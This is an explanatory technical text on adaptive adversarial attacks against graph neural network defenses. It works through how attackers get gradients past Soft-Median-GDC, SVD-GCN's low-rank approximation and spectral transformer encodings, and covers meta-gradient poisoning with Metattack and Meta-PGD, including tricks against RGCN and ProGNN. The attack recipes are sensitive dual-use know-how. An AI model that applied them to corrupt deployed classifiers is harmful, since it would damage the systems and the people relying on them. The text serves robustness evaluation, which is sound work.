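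For a gradient search, the bigger obstacle is that the defense computes distances only to existing neighbors. If node *j* is not among them, the code never computes the weight it would receive, so the link has no gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore compute the distance from each node's median to all other nodes during the attack. Each absent link can then receive a gradient that reflects how strongly the soft median would discount it. On Cora ML, this requires about 6.2 million distances per layer, compared with about 159,000 for 64 neighbors per node. The change also alters the distance values, so the final test should not include it.

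Even with a gradient for every link, PGD benefits from starting with a perturbation found on an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their global attacks were weaker without this starting point.

The soft median is still a stronger obstacle than the Jaccard filter. In the transfer test, accuracy under PRBCD was 0.645 for an undefended GCN, 0.674 for a GCN with only the PageRank step, and 0.752 for the full defense, so most of the gain came from the median. But the perturbations were optimized without either component, so this result is little evidence of how the defense would perform against an adaptive attack.

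The defense also has a theoretical guarantee, but it only ensures that an attacker must control about half of a node's inputs to move the soft median arbitrarily far. A node close to the decision boundary changes its label after a much smaller shift, which needs fewer hostile neighbors. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* warns that the guarantee does not prove robustness against attacks. In one of its tests, a PGD attack on 25% of the links moved the aggregated features only about 20% less with the soft median than with a GCN's weighted sum.

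### The edges that get through

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the edge flips in their strongest attacks on each defense. Against Jaccard-GCN, the attacks flipped edges between nodes with at least some similarity, as the filter requires. But these nodes belonged to the same class about as often as in attacks on an undefended GCN. Nodes that share words evidently differ in topic often enough for harmful links to pass this filter.

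Attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features, presumably because such links pass its cosine test and receive a high weight. Local attacks on Soft-Median-GDC showed a weaker form of this tendency, consistent with the example where a moderately different neighbor shifted the result more than an extreme one. The tendency disappeared in global attacks, probably because many hostile links move the medians, so links that would have been outliers on the clean graph no longer are.

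Attacks on every model mostly added links. Deletions made up a larger share of the changes against GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC than against the other models, and they were more important in local attacks than in global ones. This makes sense because both defenses can give less weight to a suspicious new neighbor but can't restore a trustworthy one that the attacker has removed.

The flips against these two defenses also involved two nodes of the same class more often than the flips against a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this as a hint that the defenses filter out some links between classes and force the attack to adapt. But the attacks on these defenses also deleted more links, which may explain part of the difference. The averages cover both added and deleted links, and about 80% of the existing links in Cora ML join papers of the same class. An attack that deletes more links would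 therefore have more same-class pairs among its flips, and probably more similar features, even if the links it added were no different.

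## Getting gradients past a low-rank approximation of the graph

Each entry in SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation depends on all the links in the graph, so an attacker can't list the pairs it will delete the way they can with the Jaccard filter. Differentiating through the approximation is possible in principle but numerically unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the approximation during the search with a simpler formula that gives each candidate edge a fixed weight.

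### Keeping the strongest patterns

Any symmetric matrix is a sum of patterns:

$$A = \sum_k \lambda_k\, u_k u_k^\top$$

Each eigenvector $u_k$ contains one number per node, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ sets the strength of the pattern. A strong pattern might be a hub with its neighbors or a group of densely linked papers. The singular values $\sigma_k$ are the absolute values $|\lambda_k|$, sorted from largest to smallest. SVD-GCN keeps the *r* strongest patterns and drops the others:

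$$\text{LRA}(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \lambda_k\, u_k u_k^\top$$

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) proposed this defense in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* after comparing the singular values of graphs before and after Nettack attacked a node. The attack changed the small singular values but hardly changed the large ones. Entezari and colleagues suggest this is because Nettack touches only a few nodes, so it affects the matrix less than the graph's regular structure does.

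The low-rank defense worked best at rank 10 in a test of ranks 5, 10, 15 and 50, though the 2022 study used rank 50. The defense approximates the feature matrix in the same way as the graph and retrains the GCN on the result. Under Nettack on Cora ML, the GCN classified 1% of the targets correctly without the defense and 59% with it. The defense also discards useful detail, and on the clean graph it lowered the share of correctly classified targets from 82% to 76%.

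Entezari and colleagues also argued theoretically that the approximation eliminates Nettack's attack if the largest singular value of the matrix of changes is smaller than $\sigma_r$. For *n* flips that all involve the target, that value is $\sqrt{n}$. At rank 10, they estimated that only about 0.2% of the nodes in Cora ML have as many as $\sigma_{10}^2$ links, so nearly all targets should be safe. But they compared only the strength of the patterns and ignored which nodes the flips connect. A flip that attaches a node to one of the kept patterns can survive even if it is weak on its own.

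### Why the gradient is unstable

A gradient attack needs to know how the kept eigenvectors respond to a small change $\delta A$. To first order, the equation $A u_i = \lambda_i u_i$ becomes

$$A\,\delta u_i + \delta A\, u_i = \lambda_i\,\delta u_i + \delta\lambda_i\, u_i$$

Multiplying by another eigenvector $u_j$ removes the last term, because eigenvectors are perpendicular, and leaves

$$u_j^\top \delta u_i = \frac{u_j^\top\, \delta A\, u_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}$$

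The left side measures how far $u_i$ turns toward $u_j$. If the eigenvalues are 2.00 and 1.99, the division multiplies the effect of the change by 100. If they differ by 0.0001, the factor is 10,000, and if they are equal, the derivative doesn't exist. According to the PyTorch documentation, gradients through eigenvectors are finite only when the eigenvalues are distinct, and they are unstable when two are close.

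The derivatives of a singular value decomposition divide by $\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_j^2$, which is also zero for eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign, such as 2 and −2. These pairs occur in every graph whose nodes form two groups with links only between the groups.

Some of this instability is an artifact of the calculation. When two kept eigenvectors turn toward each other, their combined contribution to LRA(*A*) stays stable, so the huge terms should cancel. Software that differentiates each eigenvector separately may still produce infinities or large rounding errors. The instability is real when a kept eigenvector and a discarded one have almost equal singular values, because a tiny change to a link can then change which one is kept. With a cutoff at the fiftieth of 2,485 singular values, the fifty-first may well be almost as large as the fiftieth.

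### A weight for every candidate edge

The replacement avoids differentiating eigenvectors by assuming that they don't move. Let *P* be the projection onto the kept eigenvectors:

$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_k u_k^\top, \qquad \text{LRA}(A) = PA$$

If the attack barely changes these eigenvectors, the same projection still works on the modified graph:

$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx P(A + \delta A) = \text{LRA}(A) + P\,\delta A$$

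The product $P\,\delta A$ spreads each flip over many pairs of nodes. Its entry for nodes *i* and *j* is

$$(P\,\delta A)_{ij} = P_{ii}\,\delta A_{ij} + \sum_{k \ne i} P_{ik}\,\delta A_{kj}$$

The first term is the effect of flipping the link between *i* and *j* on that link's own value, and the sum collects the side effects of other flips. The replacement keeps only the first term. The entry for *j* and *i* has the factor $P_{jj}$ instead, and averaging the two makes the result symmetric:

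$$\text{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

The symbol ∘ means that each entry of $\delta A$ is multiplied by the matching entry of *W*.

The attacker computes LRA(*A*) and *W* once, before the search. During the search, the GCN receives LRA(*A*) plus the weighted flips. The gradient for a candidate edge is the ordinary GCN gradient at that entry multiplied by $W_{ij}$, so PGD and the greedy attacks run without further changes.

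In deriving this formula, Mujkanovic and colleagues incorrectly describe *A* as positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The diagonal of *A* is zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero, and some must be negative if the graph has any links. The error doesn't affect the projection, which works for eigenvalues of either sign. But an attacker who writes the code from scratch has to select the *r* eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. Selecting by signed value would drop large negative eigenvalues that the defense keeps.

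### A star, a pair and an isolated node

An eight-node graph shows what the weights capture. Node 0 is linked to nodes 1 through 4, nodes 5 and 6 are linked to each other, and node 7 has no links. The star around node 0 has eigenvalues 2 and −2, the pair has 1 and −1, and the other four eigenvalues are zero.

With a rank of 2, the defense keeps the two patterns of the star:

$$u_\pm = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(1,\; \pm\tfrac12,\; \pm\tfrac12,\; \pm\tfrac12,\; \pm\tfrac12,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0\right)$$

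The approximation reproduces the star exactly and deletes the link between nodes 5 and 6. Squaring each node's entries and adding them gives the diagonal of *P*, which is 1 for the hub, 1/4 for each leaf and 0 for nodes 5, 6 and 7.

The table compares the weights of four possible new links with the values these links get when the defense decomposes the modified graph.

| Added link | Weight *W* | Value in the exact approximation |
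|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| 1–2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1–5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 0 |

The link between nodes 0 and 5 survives because node 5 becomes part of the star's pattern. By the argument of Entezari and colleagues, the approximation should have removed this link, since the change has a largest singular value of only 1, half of $\sigma_2$. The link between nodes 6 and 7 disappears because it only extends the pair to a chain, whose strongest pattern has a singular value of 1.41, below the star's 2.

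The weights clearly separate the link that survives best from the one that vanishes, but they don't predict the exact values, and they put the two middle links in the wrong order. *W* is therefore useful to the search as a rough ranking of where flips are likely to have an effect.

Part of the error comes from side effects that the formula omits. After the attacker adds the link between nodes 0 and 5, the value for the existing link between 5 and 6 rises from 0 to 0.28 in the exact approximation. Node 6 also gets a value of 0.22 with each of the four leaves, though it has no link to any of them. The GCN passes information along all of these as weak links.

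### When the patterns move

The assumption that the eigenvectors barely move is safest for small, scattered changes. The matrix of changes for 100 edge flips has a largest singular value of 1 if no two flips share a node, but 10 if they all involve the same node. The gap between the kept eigenvalues and the nearest discarded one also matters, because if it is tiny, even a small change can move the eigenvectors a lot.

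Suppose the example graph had three more isolated nodes, 8, 9 and 10. The attacker links node 6 to nodes 7, 8, 9 and 10, which creates a second star with five links and singular values of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. These are larger than the first star's singular values, so the rank-2 approximation now keeps the second star and deletes the first. The four flips therefore remove all four of the first star's links from the model's input, although the attacker flipped none of those links. On the clean graph, *W* was zero for all four flips, so a gradient search that relied on it would never have tried them.

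Recomputing *P* during a greedy attack helps the search follow gradual changes but requires extra decompositions. It would not have found this attack, because the weights stay at zero until the second star is as strong as the first. A search that runs the complete defense, such as Greedy Brute Force or EvA, measures the real effect of each set of flips, but a greedy search would still make no measurable progress with the first two links.

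Running the original defense requires a new decomposition of each modified graph, whether in the final test or when choosing among PGD's sampled graphs. Evaluating 100 samples takes only 100 decompositions.

### Why the attacks move to hubs

The diagonal entries of *P* add up to the rank, so at rank 50 on Cora ML the average $P_{ii}$ is 50/2,485, or about 0.02. A flip between two typical papers has a weight of about 0.02, so the attacker has to look for pairs with larger weights.

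Well-connected papers are the natural candidates. The diagonal of $A^2$ counts each node's links, which gives

$$\deg_i = \sum_k \lambda_k^2\, u_{ki}^2 \;\ge\; \sigma_r^2\, P_{ii}, \qquad \text{so} \quad P_{ii} \le \frac{\deg_i}{\sigma_r^2}$$

where $\deg_i$ is the number of links of node *i* and $u_{ki}$ is its entry in $u_k$. A node with few links can have only a small $P_{ii}$ if the weakest kept pattern is strong. The hub and the leaves in the example reach this limit exactly. Having many links isn't sufficient for a high value, since the node also has to belong to a kept pattern. But an attacker whose target has few links can still choose a hub as its new neighbor, because *W* averages the values of the two nodes.

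Mujkanovic and colleagues found this tendency in their strongest attacks on SVD-GCN, which shifted toward high-degree nodes and toward low frequencies, the broad patterns in which linked nodes have similar values. Nettack does the opposite, and that behavior inspired the defense. The defense thus makes the attacker use links to high-degree nodes, which often do less damage to an undefended GCN because its normalization gives them little weight.

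Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same weights to adapt Nettack's scores to the defense. Suppose one flip would lower the target's margin by 0.6 and has a weight of 0.02, while another would lower it by 0.1 and has a weight of 0.3. Multiplying the reductions by the weights gives 0.012 and 0.03, so the second flip now scores higher. Nettack keeps most of its speed because computing *W* takes only one decomposition.

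### The designers' own attack

Entezari and colleagues had already asked what would happen if an attack targeted the large singular values. Their attack, LowBlow, starts with the matrix of changes that Nettack made. It replaces the strongest patterns in this matrix with strong patterns from the original graph, rebuilds the matrix and adds it to *A*. They did the same with the feature matrix.

LowBlow did considerably better than Nettack against the defense. The table shows the share of target nodes that the GCN still classified correctly.

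| Graph | Nettack, no defense | Nettack, rank-10 defense | LowBlow, no defense | LowBlow, rank-10 defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 2% | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| Cora ML | 1% | 59% | 6% | 35% |
| Political blogs | 6% | 62% | 6% | 38% |

However, LowBlow doesn't produce a graph an attacker could create by flipping edges. Its patterns have fractional values for many node pairs, so the result is a dense, weighted matrix far outside Φ(*A*). These results show that the defense is sensitive to changes in its strongest patterns, but not that a few ordinary edge flips can cause such changes.

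Entezari and colleagues rejected the attack for a different reason. LowBlow visibly changed the distribution of link counts, mainly among the nodes with the most links. When they kept only the edge changes that preserved this distribution, the attack again affected mostly the small singular values. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks on graphs show up in the small singular values, where the defense can remove them.

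This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Filtering the edges of one attack that was never designed to consist of whole flips gives little evidence of what a direct search for such flips would find. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran that search, using *W* to guide it, and caused the collapse on Cora ML described earlier with only 101 flips. They did not require the flips to preserve the distribution of link counts, so they tested a different set of permitted graphs. But the defense's weakness clearly doesn't depend on dense or fractional changes.

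*PEANUT* (2026) returns to weighted perturbations and aligns them with the eigenvectors of the graph. On Cora, the low-rank approximation failed to filter them out, and accuracy fell much more when the rank was very low. Lowering the rank therefore doesn't reliably make the defense safer, even though it removes more of the detail in which Nettack's changes appear. SVD-GCN still serves as a baseline in tests with standard attacks. *GJDNet* (2026) proposes another defense and compares it with SVD-GCN under random changes, a global attack called Min-Max, and Nettack. The Nettack comparison in particular is likely to overstate the robustness of SVD-GCN, since the low-rank approximation was a response to that attack.

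### Spectral encodings in graph transformers

The same instability appears in models that use eigenvectors for a different purpose. A graph transformer lets every node exchange information with every other node, linked or not, so it needs another way to take the graph into account. Many versions attach a positional encoding to each node. The Spectral Attention Network (SAN) builds this encoding from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, $L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. Here *D* contains each node's number of links, without the extra one that a GCN adds.

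Fixing the eigenvectors, as the attack on SVD-GCN does, would remove exactly the signal that the attacker needs here. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* instead uses the first-order formula for how they move, starting from the eigenvectors of the clean graph:

$$\tilde u_i \approx u_i + \sum_{j:\,\lambda_j \ne \lambda_i} \frac{u_j^\top\, \delta L\, u_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}\; u_j$$

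This needs no differentiation through a decomposition. Close eigenvalues still produce large factors, but the formula leaves out pairs that are exactly equal.

Repeated eigenvalues need care because their eigenvectors aren't unique. For example, the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix has the eigenvalue 1 twice, and software might return the eigenvectors $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Adding any tiny nonzero number to one diagonal entry changes the eigenvectors to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a jump of 45 degrees. The attack avoids this jump by choosing $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the start, since they are equally valid for the unperturbed matrix. In general, it finds the right eigenvectors by eigendecomposing the perturbation restricted to the space spanned by the repeated eigenvalue's eigenvectors.

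The paper also tests an alternative that differentiates through the decomposition directly. It first shifts the eigenvalues so that they differ by at least 0.0001, using the smallest total shift that achieves this and leaving the eigenvectors unchanged. An earlier spectral attack added random noise to the adjacency matrix for the same purpose, which usually separates repeated eigenvalues but doesn't guarantee it. A gap of 0.0001 still allows factors of up to 10,000 in the gradient, so the gradient is finite but can still be large.

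Both methods gave the search useful gradients. The experiment used CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs in which the model must assign each node to one of six groups. The attack could flip 1% of the links, and SAN's accuracy on the clean graphs was 76.1%. SAN uses links both in its encodings and in its attention, which treats linked and unlinked pairs of nodes differently. The attack relaxes the attention by weighting each pair's contribution by the probability that the link is present or absent.

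| Parts of SAN that the search relaxed | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| None (random search) | 65.7% |
| Encodings, first-order formula | 57.1% |
| Encodings, separated eigenvalues | 55.1% |
| Attention only | 53.9% |
| Attention and first-order formula | 54.0% |
| Attention and separated eigenvalues | 54.4% |

Once the search had a gradient through the attention, adding one through the eigenvectors made no clear difference. On a set of small networks of users who shared political news, where the attacker could add existing users from other networks, it appeared to weaken the attack. Accuracy fell from 86% to 77.5% without the spectral gradient, but only to 83.5% with the first-order formula. An attacker should therefore test whether the rest of the model already provides a good enough gradient before working on the eigenvectors. With SVD-GCN, the attacker can't skip the gradient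 through the approximation, because the links reach the GCN only through it.

On Reddit Threads, a collection of small discussion networks without node features, the adaptive spectral attack on SAN also did less damage than a simpler transfer attack, which used PRBCD to find perturbations on an ordinary GCN and then applied them to SAN. The paper suggests that the first-order formula may add noise to the gradient or make the loss harder to optimize. Reporting only the adaptive attack would have overstated SAN's robustness.

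## Attacking a defense through its training

The searches described so far attack a trained model. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so each edge flip also changes the parameters the model learns. The attacker can ignore this effect, find a perturbation against a trained model, and apply it unchanged to the training graph. Alternatively, the attacker can compute a gradient through the training process to estimate how a flip would affect the resulting model.

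Reusing an evasion perturbation takes only one extra training run. Mujkanovic and colleagues used it for all their local poisoning attacks and for the experiment on arXiv. For global attacks on the smaller graphs, they also tried differentiating through the training, which almost always did more damage. Xu and colleagues had proposed a compromise that alternates between updating the graph and the parameters, but it was even weaker than reusing an evasion perturbation.

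### The meta-gradient

A model with a single parameter θ shows what an evasion gradient leaves out. Let *p* be a number in the training data that the attacker controls, and let the training loss be $\tfrac12(\theta - p)^2$, so training pulls θ toward *p*. If θ starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, two steps of gradient descent give

$$\theta_1 = 0 - 0.5\,(0 - p) = 0.5p, \qquad \theta_2 = 0.5p - 0.5\,(0.5p - p) = 0.75p$$

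Suppose the attacker wants θ to be as large as possible. Raising *p* by 0.1 raises the trained value of θ by 0.075, so the gradient is 0.75. An evasion attack treats the trained value of θ as fixed, so changing *p* has no effect and the gradient is 0.

The value 0.75 is a meta-gradient, the gradient of the attack loss computed through the model's training. For a GNN trained for *T* steps with learning rate α, it is

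$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{attack}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

The partial derivative $\partial \ell_{\text{attack}}/\partial A$ is the evasion gradient. The product after it measures how the graph affects the loss through the trained parameters. To compute this product, the software records all *T* training steps and works backward through them, which is called unrolling the training.

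A poisoning attack can do much more damage through the weights a model learns than through the changes to the graph it predicts on. When Zügner and Günnemann used such an attack to modify 25% of the links in Cora ML, almost all of the damage came through the weights. A GCN trained on the clean graph lost little accuracy on the poisoned graph, but one trained on the poisoned graph had low accuracy even on the clean graph.

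### Metattack

Metattack makes one greedy flip per meta-gradient:

1. Train a surrogate model on the clean graph and use it to predict the labels of the unlabeled nodes.
2. Start from new random parameters and train the surrogate for *T* steps on the current graph, recording every step.
3. Compute the attack loss on the unlabeled nodes, using the predicted labels, and work backward through the training to get the meta-gradient of every candidate edge.
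4. Reverse the sign for links that are present, as in an evasion attack, and make the permitted flip with the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The original surrogate is the simplified GCN from Nettack, trained for 100 steps with momentum. In this threat model, the attacker doesn't know the test nodes' labels and has to predict them. An attacker who knows them, as in the 2022 study, can skip step 1.

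The table shows the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on the modified graph, when each attack had a budget of 5% of the links. The first-order attack works like Metattack but treats the trained weights as fixed when it computes each gradient. DICE is a random baseline that uses the true labels to remove links within classes and add links between them.

| Attack | Cora ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
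|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The first-order attack did worse than random flips on all three graphs, so the evasion gradient worked poorly for choosing poisoning perturbations in this setting. The evasion perturbations that Mujkanovic and colleagues reused were much more effective, probably because they came from stronger searches with losses that waste less of the budget.

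Metattack worked about as well with guessed test labels as with the true ones. With the true labels, it caused more misclassifications on the political blogs dataset (25.6%) but fewer on Cora ML (21.0%).

### Meta-PGD

Metattack is greedy and can't revise its earlier flips, so Mujkanovic and colleagues combined meta-gradients with PGD. They call the result Meta-PGD:

1. Choose initial flip weights, either zero or a perturbation that worked on another model.
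2. Train the model from its initial parameters on the relaxed graph, recording every step.
3. Compute the attack loss of the trained model and its meta-gradient with respect to the flip weights.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then project them onto the budget as in PGD.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then sample real graphs from the weights and keep the strongest.

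The attack on the undefended GCN keeps PGD's 200 steps and 100 samples but lowers the base learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and clips the gradient whenever its length exceeds 1. Both changes make the search's updates smaller, which is sensible because a small change to the graph at the start of training can have a large effect by the end.

Meta-PGD was slightly stronger than Metattack overall, but not on every defense. Metattack trains the model once per flip, which means 126 times for a budget of 2.5% on Cora ML and 760 times for 15%. Meta-PGD trains it 200 times during the search, whatever the budget. But like PGD, it needs a separate search for each budget, so Metattack takes less compute to measure accuracy across a range of budgets.

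### Memory and the number of unrolled steps

Unrolling needs memory for the weights at every training step in addition to the gradient for every pair of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann give the total as

$$O\left(N^2 + T\,|\theta|\right)$$

for *N* nodes and $|\theta|$ weights. Metattack's surrogate has about 10,000 weights on Cora ML, with its 1,433 words and seven topics, so 100 steps take about 4 megabytes. A single dense matrix over all pairs of nodes takes 25.

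Attacking a defense this way can take far more memory. The attack on GNNGuard computes similarities for all pairs of nodes in both layers. Storing one such matrix per layer for each of 100 training steps would take 5 gigabytes, and the calculation produces several per layer at each step. Ngo and colleagues found that FGA runs out of memory on the arXiv graph even though it computes only a single gradient.

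The simplest way to save computation is to unroll fewer steps. In the one-parameter model, the meta-gradient after *T* steps is $1 - 0.5^T$, so ten steps bring it within 0.1% of its final value of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would be $1 - 0.99^T$, which is only 0.10 after ten steps and 0.63 after 100. The number of steps the attacker needs therefore depends on how quickly the model learns.

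Zügner and Günnemann also ran Metattack with ten steps instead of 100. The shorter version was stronger on Cora ML, where 29.7% of nodes were misclassified. It was weaker on Citeseer (29.9%) and the political blogs (17.4%), though the error rate on the blogs was still well above the clean rate. Because more unrolling does not always strengthen the attack, the number of steps is a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

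Other approximations avoid storing any of the training steps. One heuristic from the same paper adds up the gradients of the loss with respect to the graph at each training step, treating the weights at that step as fixed. The best version on Cora ML caused 21.8% of nodes to be misclassified, a rate between those of the first-order attack and Metattack. On PubMed, which has nearly 20,000 nodes, the heuristic raised a GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4%.

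Liu et al. (2023) let the graph take continuous values during the attack and replace the full inner training with a single step of fine-tuning on the surrogate. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) also unrolls only a few training steps, but uses them to search for a graph with a chosen number of links on which a GNN can learn to predict about as accurately as on the original.

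*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains its surrogate for a limited number of steps and then uses a first-order gradient. This loses less than it would in Metattack because the paper describes a backdoor attack, which trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger is attached to a node. The trigger is also present when the model makes its prediction, so a gradient with fixed weights still contains useful information about it. The first-order results in the table above are a reason to avoid this approximation for edge flips that work mainly by corrupting the weights.

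If enough memory is available, computing a more exact gradient through training may be worthwhile. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used such a gradient to poison ordinary training samples rather than graphs, and outperformed the best earlier attack by an order of magnitude.

### Why the optimizer matters

GCNs and most of the defenses normally train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Metattack was nearly always stronger when the unrolled training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead. For the GCN, they used 100 training steps and a learning rate of 1. With Adam, Metattack was weaker than reusing evasion perturbations, so anyone who tested only the Adam version would have wrongly concluded that unrolling wasn't worthwhile.

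They do not explain the difference, but Adam's formula suggests a reason. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of the gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ removes most of the information about the gradient's size. On the first step the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1, so the weight moves by α however large the gradient is.

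In the one-parameter model with *p* = 1, Adam's first step takes θ to 0.5. The step would be the same if *p* were 1.1, so the meta-gradient after it is practically zero. After two steps with Adam's usual settings, θ is 0.97 and the meta-gradient is only 0.07, compared with 0.75 for gradient descent. Adam brings θ closer to *p* than gradient descent does, but the attacker learns much less about the effect of changing *p*.

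The division can also cause the opposite problem. For a weight whose gradient is almost zero, the derivative of the first update can reach α/ε, which is a million for a learning rate α of 0.01 and an ε of $10^{-8}$. A few such weights could dominate the meta-gradient. SGD multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it causes neither problem.

As with any change to a defense, the attacker uses SGD only for the search and restores the original optimizer for the final test.

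### Which links a meta-gradient selects

Meta-gradient attacks and evasion attacks flip very different edges. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024) counted the flips on Citeseer, with a budget of 5% and labels for 10% of the nodes, in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*. The table gives averages.

| Attack | Both nodes labeled | One node labeled | Neither node labeled |
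|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |

Metattack almost never flipped edges between two unlabeled nodes, although such pairs make up about 81% of all node pairs. Yoon and colleagues trace this to the training loss, which covers only the labeled nodes. Flips near these nodes influence the weights most and therefore get the largest meta-gradients. When the researchers fixed the surrogate's parameters, the attack flipped more edges between unlabeled nodes.

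They regard the concentration as a flaw because the attack misses harmful flips elsewhere. They propose Metacon, which adds the unlabeled nodes to the surrogate's training objective. But the concentration probably also explains much of why meta-gradients are effective. Corrupting the neighborhoods of the labeled nodes gives the model misleading examples to learn from, which fits the finding that Metattack works by making the model learn bad weights.

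Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, compared these attacks with their own, MetaDist. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a GCN trained on each poisoned graph, with an attack budget of 5%. The Metacon result is for the first of the two versions they tested.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Political blogs | Cora ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 83.7 | 72.4 | 93.2 | 85.7 |
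| PGD with a margin loss | 80.5 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Metattack | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| Metacon | 76.8 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 78.6 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

PGD, which spreads its flips over the unlabeled nodes, was much weaker than Metattack on all four graphs. Metacon was stronger than Metattack on three of them, so considering more of the graph helps modestly.

MetaDist changes the target labels and the loss. Metattack assigns each unlabeled node a single predicted class at the start and never updates it. MetaDist instead uses the class probabilities *P* from a teacher model, initially trained on the clean graph. After each flip, the attack trains a student model on the modified graph and adjusts the teacher by one small step, using the student's training gradient. The attack then looks for the flip that most increases the reverse KL divergence between the student's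 probabilities *Q* and the teacher's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The gradient of this loss is small when the student agrees with the teacher or confidently disagrees, so the attack concentrates on uncertain nodes, much as attacks that use the tanh logit margin do. On Cora, switching to the ordinary KL divergence raised the GCN's accuracy after the attack from 67.2% to 75.0%, which is almost the same as its accuracy after Metattack. Leaving the teacher unchanged raised it only to 68.4%.

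Most of the gain on Cora thus came from the loss. An adaptive attacker who already knows the labels may get a similar benefit from the tanh logit margin, which the comparison did not include. Peng and Xu also applied their poisoned graphs to ProGNN and RGCN, but they had searched for them on an ordinary GCN. These were transfer attacks, so the accuracies are weak evidence of how either defense would perform against an attack on its own training.

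### RGCN: one constant

RGCN needs only a small change. A direct gradient attack was already strong against the trained model, but unrolling the training caused numerical problems. RGCN computes a node's final scores by adding random noise to the mean of its Gaussian distribution:

$$z = M + R\,\sqrt{V + \varepsilon}$$

Here *M* is the mean, *V* is the variance and *R* is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The defense sets ε to $10^{-8}$. When *V* is zero, the derivative of the square root is $1/(2\sqrt{\varepsilon})$, or 5,000. Each training step can contribute a factor like this to the meta-gradient.

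Mujkanovic and colleagues raised ε to $10^{-2}$ for Metattack and Meta-PGD, which lowers the derivative to 5. This changes training slightly, because a node with zero variance now gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.0001.

### ProGNN: a perturbation that worked for one seed

ProGNN is much harder to attack because it learns a new graph during training. It starts with a copy *S* of the adjacency matrix and trains a GCN on it. In the configuration from the 2022 study, it also updates *S* every second training step:

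1. Take a gradient step that lowers the classification loss, keeps *S* close to the original graph and weakens links between nodes with different features.
2. Compute the singular values of *S*, subtract a constant from each and set any negative results to zero.
3. Subtract another constant from the size of every entry, again stopping at zero, and clip the entries to the range from 0 to 1.

Step 2 penalizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, by subtracting a constant from each singular value and setting any negative result to zero. With a constant of 0.5, singular values of 5, 2 and 0.3 become 4.5, 1.5 and 0, which removes the weakest pattern. The step is slow because each update needs a full decomposition of the matrix. An attacker who unrolled it would also face unstable gradients like those of SVD-GCN, repeated dozens of times within each training run.

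Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped the nuclear norm step during the search. This reduced the computation needed for training without weakening the attack, and removed the obstacle to the meta-gradient.

Evasion perturbations reused for poisoning worked only if ProGNN trained again with the same random seed, the number that determines its initial weights and other random choices. Training with another seed produced a different model, and much of the damage disappeared.

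For example, suppose one flip lowers a node's margin by 0.6 in the model the attacker trained but has no effect in models trained with two other seeds. Another flip lowers it by 0.3 in all three. A search on the attacker's model selects the first flip, although its average effect is only 0.2 and the attacker needs the flip that works for every seed.

The remedy is to train several auxiliary models on the clean graph with different seeds. At each PGD step, the attack picks one at random and uses its gradient. An edge flip keeps its weight only if it helps against most of the models, and each step takes no longer than it would with a single model.

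In a separate experiment on Cora ML, Mujkanovic and colleagues measured how much knowing the model's seed helps a global attack. They reused perturbations on a model with the same seed, on one with a different seed, and on one with a different seed after a search with several auxiliary models. Knowing the seed helped against both the GCN and ProGNN. The advantage was particularly large against ProGNN with the settings they had tuned for robustness, but using auxiliary models removed much of it. Without them, ProGNN would have looked more robust than it was because the attack had adapted to one outcome of its training.

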